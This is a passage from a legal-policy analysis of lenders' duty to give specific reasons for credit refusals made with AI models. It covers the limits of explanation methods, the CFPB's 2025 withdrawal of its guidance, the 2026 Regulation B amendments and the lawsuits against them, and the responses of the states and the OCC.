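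Shanklin and colleagues showed that this can keep the most useful reason off a notice. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 units of risk together but nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent applications add 2.5. Shapley values give 2 units each to history and use, so a notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and applications. Yet correcting either history or use would remove 4 units, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would not learn from the notice that it mattered.

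Lenders could instead rank factors by how much correcting each one would help, but that fails in other cases. Suppose a lender applies a single penalty if an applicant has either of two problems, and someone has both. Fixing only one would leave the penalty in place, so neither problem would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues also proved that three standard measures of whether an explanation is faithful to a model can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. A lender told to validate its explanations would still have to choose which measure to use.

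When a model's inputs interact, there may be several defensible sets of reasons for a refusal, although NCLC's phrase "real, underlying reasons" suggests that there is always a single correct set, which a careful lender could find. That doesn't excuse a lender that gives no specific reason, because anyone who can run a model can change its inputs and see what happens to the score. The law doesn't require a unique answer either, as the official interpretations already allow more than one method. It does require the reasons to describe the factors the model actually scored, which a tool that does no better than chance can't reliably do.

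A lender could also abuse the freedom to choose a method by trying several comparisons and sending whichever reason looked most innocent, which would defeat the purpose of deterring discrimination. Lenders could guard against this by choosing the comparison group and the treatment of interactions before they turn anyone down, and by keeping a record for examiners to check. They could also validate their tools by testing them against random and correlated inputs, as Blattner and colleagues did.

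## What remains of the duty after the circulars were withdrawn

The CFPB never set standards for choosing or testing explanation methods, and on 12 May 2025 it withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B. But applicants have lost some guidance on what counts as specific, and they can expect less help from the CFPB in enforcing the duty.

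### The CFPB's reasons

In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB said that its past guidance had often gone beyond the statutes and imposed costs on firms without the public comment that a regulation requires. It then gave three reasons for the withdrawal and considered each sufficient by itself.

The CFPB withdrew the documents under a new policy of issuing guidance only when it is necessary and makes compliance cheaper. Staff had not yet checked every document against that test, and the CFPB preferred to withdraw them during the review rather than leave possibly unlawful burdens in place. It also said it had less need for guidance because it was reducing its enforcement to what the law requires, given that other federal and state bodies do overlapping work. It did not think firms' reliance on the documents was a reason to keep them, because firms know that guidance generally doesn't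 bind them and the CFPB would not prioritize pursuing those that departed from it. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it might reissue some of the documents.

The complaint about procedure has some force against the 2022 circular's endnote on validation, but much less against the rest of the two circulars, which mostly restated Regulation B. The argument about enforcement applies poorly to the circulars because the CFPB had written them for the other bodies that enforce ECOA. If those bodies are to do more of the enforcement, guidance is more useful to them.

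### NCLC's reply

NCLC (2025) replied that month in *Continued Vitality of 67 Withdrawn CFPB Guidance Documents*, an article for consumer lawyers. It pointed out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations were unchanged. The CFPB had adopted the official interpretations after public comment and could not easily withdraw them. A future director could also restore the circulars as quickly as this one had removed them.

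NCLC also argued that the notice did not criticize any specific interpretation. This is slightly wrong. In a footnote, the CFPB objected to a 2023 opinion about the fees banks charge for account information, but it made no such objection to either circular. NCLC made a more serious mistake by leaving Circular 2023-03 off its list of withdrawn ECOA documents. The CFPB's list includes it, and a lawyer who relied on NCLC's could mistake the circular for current guidance.

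NCLC's main reply was that a well-reasoned circular is as persuasive to courts after its withdrawal as before. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Previously, they had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They may still follow the agency's reading if they find it persuasive. NCLC noted that courts still occasionally cite the Federal Trade Commission's commentary on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which the Commission withdrew in 2011.

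This argument is probably right about the 2022 circular's central claim, because a judge can check that claim against the statute, which has no exception for complex models. The comparison with the older commentary is imperfect, though, because the Commission withdrew the commentary when responsibility for the Act passed to the CFPB, not because its policy had changed. Lenders could also point out that the 2022 circular lasted just under three years and cite *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), in which the Supreme Court made the weight of an agency's view depend partly on its consistency with the agency's earlier and later statements. But the CFPB has not adopted the opposite view, and the circular's main claim agrees with official interpretations that are still in force.

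### What a refused applicant can still claim

An applicant who sues over a false or vague reason can still rely on the statute, Regulation B, the official interpretations and older cases such as *Fischl*. The withdrawal hurts them more if their case resembles one of the CFPB's examples. If a lender refused a musician because of their occupation but told them their income was insufficient, the musician could once have cited the 2023 circular as the CFPB's current view of nearly the same facts. They can still quote it, but must disclose that the CFPB has withdrawn it, and may do better to argue from the example about bank references in Appendix C. Applicants have also lost the only text in which the CFPB told lenders to validate their explanation tools.

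The withdrawal doesn't give lenders a new defence. They can't claim to have relied on it in good faith, because the CFPB offered no new interpretation of the notice duty when it withdrew the circulars. An older defence in Regulation B may matter more. A mistake in a notice is not a violation if it was an unintended mechanical, electronic or clerical error that happened despite reasonable precautions, but the lender must correct it as soon as possible. A lender whose explanation tool picked the wrong reasons might try to use this defence, but would struggle if it had never tested the tool.

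An applicant who wins can recover legal fees as well as damages. The court can also order the lender to change its practices. In a class action, ECOA caps punitive damages at the lesser of $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, which is little deterrent to a large bank.

Applicants may find it harder to prove their case than to identify a rule the lender broke. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), people who seek damages in federal court must show that a violation caused them concrete harm. Someone who spent months fixing the wrong problem may be able to show such harm, but someone who only received a vague notice may not. A false reason can also look plausible, so the applicant may have no cause to suspect it until a lawsuit forces the lender to hand over its records.

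NCLC's article cites no court decision that relied on either circular or ruled on reasons generated by AI. Its claim that the circulars will remain persuasive therefore rests on how courts generally treat guidance.

### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged. The rule amends the sections on discouraging applicants, evaluating applications, special purpose credit programs (which reserve credit for a disadvantaged group) and lenders' tests of their own practices. It does not change section 1002.9, on notices, or the commentary on that section. One revised commentary entry confirms that a lender must send the usual notice to anyone it turns down for a special purpose credit program.

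The removal of disparate impact is the change that matters most for notices. Regulation B had allowed disparate impact claims since 1977 under an "effects test". The CFPB now says that ECOA contains no such test. It argues that the Act lacks the references to effects that the Supreme Court has found in other discrimination laws, and that the test rested only on legislative history. NCLC replies that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex resembles wording that the Supreme Court has read to cover effects, and that regulators and courts had accepted the test for 50 years.

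The CFPB has a serious argument about the text, but the legislative history is unusually clear. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* called it unclear whether courts would agree with the CFPB. Under *Loper Bright*, judges need not defer to the CFPB's new reading of the Act, which helps NCLC.

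The amended regulation makes an accurate notice less useful as evidence of discrimination. Suppose a lender tells many applicants that it refused them because of their type of occupation. Under the effects test, a civil rights group could use those notices to identify the policy, then show that it excluded more women than men. The lender would have to show a legitimate business need, and could still lose if a less discriminatory policy would meet that need as well. Under the amended regulation, the notices would prove only that the lender considered occupation. The group would also need evidence that the lender chose or applied that factor to advantage or disadvantage people of one sex.

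Such evidence may be scarce when a model makes the decision. The model applies the same formula to everyone, and its developers may have included a variable simply because it improved predictions. The CFPB also deleted from its commentary a warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged under the effects test, and now says that these systems generally treat all applicants "objectively".

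A false reason could still help prove intent to discriminate, because it may suggest that the lender was hiding the real one. The lender might answer that its explanation tool had made a mistake. That could defeat the discrimination claim, but the lender would be admitting that its notice was wrong, and a wrong notice breaks the notice rule unless the defence for inadvertent errors applies.

The narrower rule on discouragement creates a different gap in the evidence. A lender now violates it only by making statements it knows or should know would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a trait such as race or age. NCLC expects more lenders to aim online advertisements for their best loans at some groups and not others. People who never apply receive no notice, so even all of a lender's notices together would not include them.

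### The lawsuits and the remaining routes to disparate impact

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other plaintiffs began the first in Washington in May 2026 by filing their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). According to NCLC, they argue that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comment and answered the comments inadequately, and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case.

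The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on 29 October 2026 in federal court in Massachusetts, with NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund as their lawyers. Rouzer reported that it concerns disparate impact, discouragement and the new limits on special purpose credit programs. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility for these programs. NCLC's Odette Williamson said that credit discrimination persists, "sometimes in new and disguised ways", in the age of AI. The CFPB did not change the section on notices, so a victory would not change what lenders must put in them. It would restore the effects test to Regulation B, which would make accurate notices more useful to people trying to prove discrimination.

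NCLC advises lawyers to bring disparate impact claims about mortgages and other home loans under the Fair Housing Act, since the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act covers such claims. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, applicants may have to rely on state law. NCLC counts credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi, but they don't all clearly cover disparate impact, and those that do may be challenged. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association wants a federal court to strike down the rule because it allegedly pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions.

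### What the states can do

On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, according to NFHA (2026). How far they can enforce ECOA's notice duty is less certain. When the CFPB withdrew the circulars, it cited state attorneys general among the enforcers whose work overlapped its own. Three days later, it rescinded its 2022 interpretation of their powers.

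The dispute is about the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the CFPB. The CFPB now argues that states can use the Act's consumer provisions against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, but not to enforce the eighteen older consumer statutes it oversees, including ECOA. NCLC replies that breaching any of those statutes also violates Dodd-Frank, which states may enforce. NCLC's reading fits the text better, because Congress let states enforce the consumer provisions without excluding the one that covers the older statutes.

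States have less power over national banks, which they can sue under Dodd-Frank only for breaking regulations. NCLC thinks this includes regulations under the older statutes, so a state could presumably sue a national bank for a notice that violates Regulation B. A bank might object that Congress meant only regulations issued under Dodd-Frank. The CFPB cites both Dodd-Frank and ECOA as its authority for Regulation B, which supports the states' case but doesn't settle the matter.

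Colorado's Department of Law has adopted AI rules that cover automated decisions about existing accounts and specify when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). ECOA gives no right to human review, and it does not require notice when a lender acts because a customer is currently behind on payments. Colorado's rules may therefore help some borrowers who would never receive an adverse action notice.

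### Federal bank regulators in November 2026

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance for its examiners on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses the term "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, following a recent executive order (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The guidance covers credit decisions, among other uses. The OCC wants examiners to look more closely at uses with greater consequences, but not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. It set no new expectations for banks. Schroeder (2026) noted in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that such guidance is not legally binding, though banks usually follow it closely.

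Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the OCC had ignored the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. In a separate report that month, it called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Applicants already have a legal right to specific reasons, and the OCC meant its guidance to supplement existing compliance checks. The audits would add more than the guarantee because they could reveal false reasons that applicants cannot detect.

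Even a stricter OCC would have limited power over the largest banks. Under Dodd-Frank, the CFPB is the main enforcer of ECOA for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The OCC can bring its own case against one of these banks only if it first recommends that the CFPB act and the CFPB does not do so within 120 days. The CFPB's retreat therefore matters most at the banks with the most customers. The Federal Trade Commission can also enforce ECOA against lenders that are not banks.

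That month, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A proxy is a neutral fact that stands in for a protected trait such as race. Under the amended Regulation B, using one is unlawful only if the lender intends to advantage or disadvantage a group. An applicant whose notice gives "rental history" as the reason can still check the record for mistakes, and if it came from a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied it. But if the record is accurate and the lender had no such intent, the applicant may have no federal discrimination claim over a car loan or credit card, even if the lender refused many people of the same race for the same reason.
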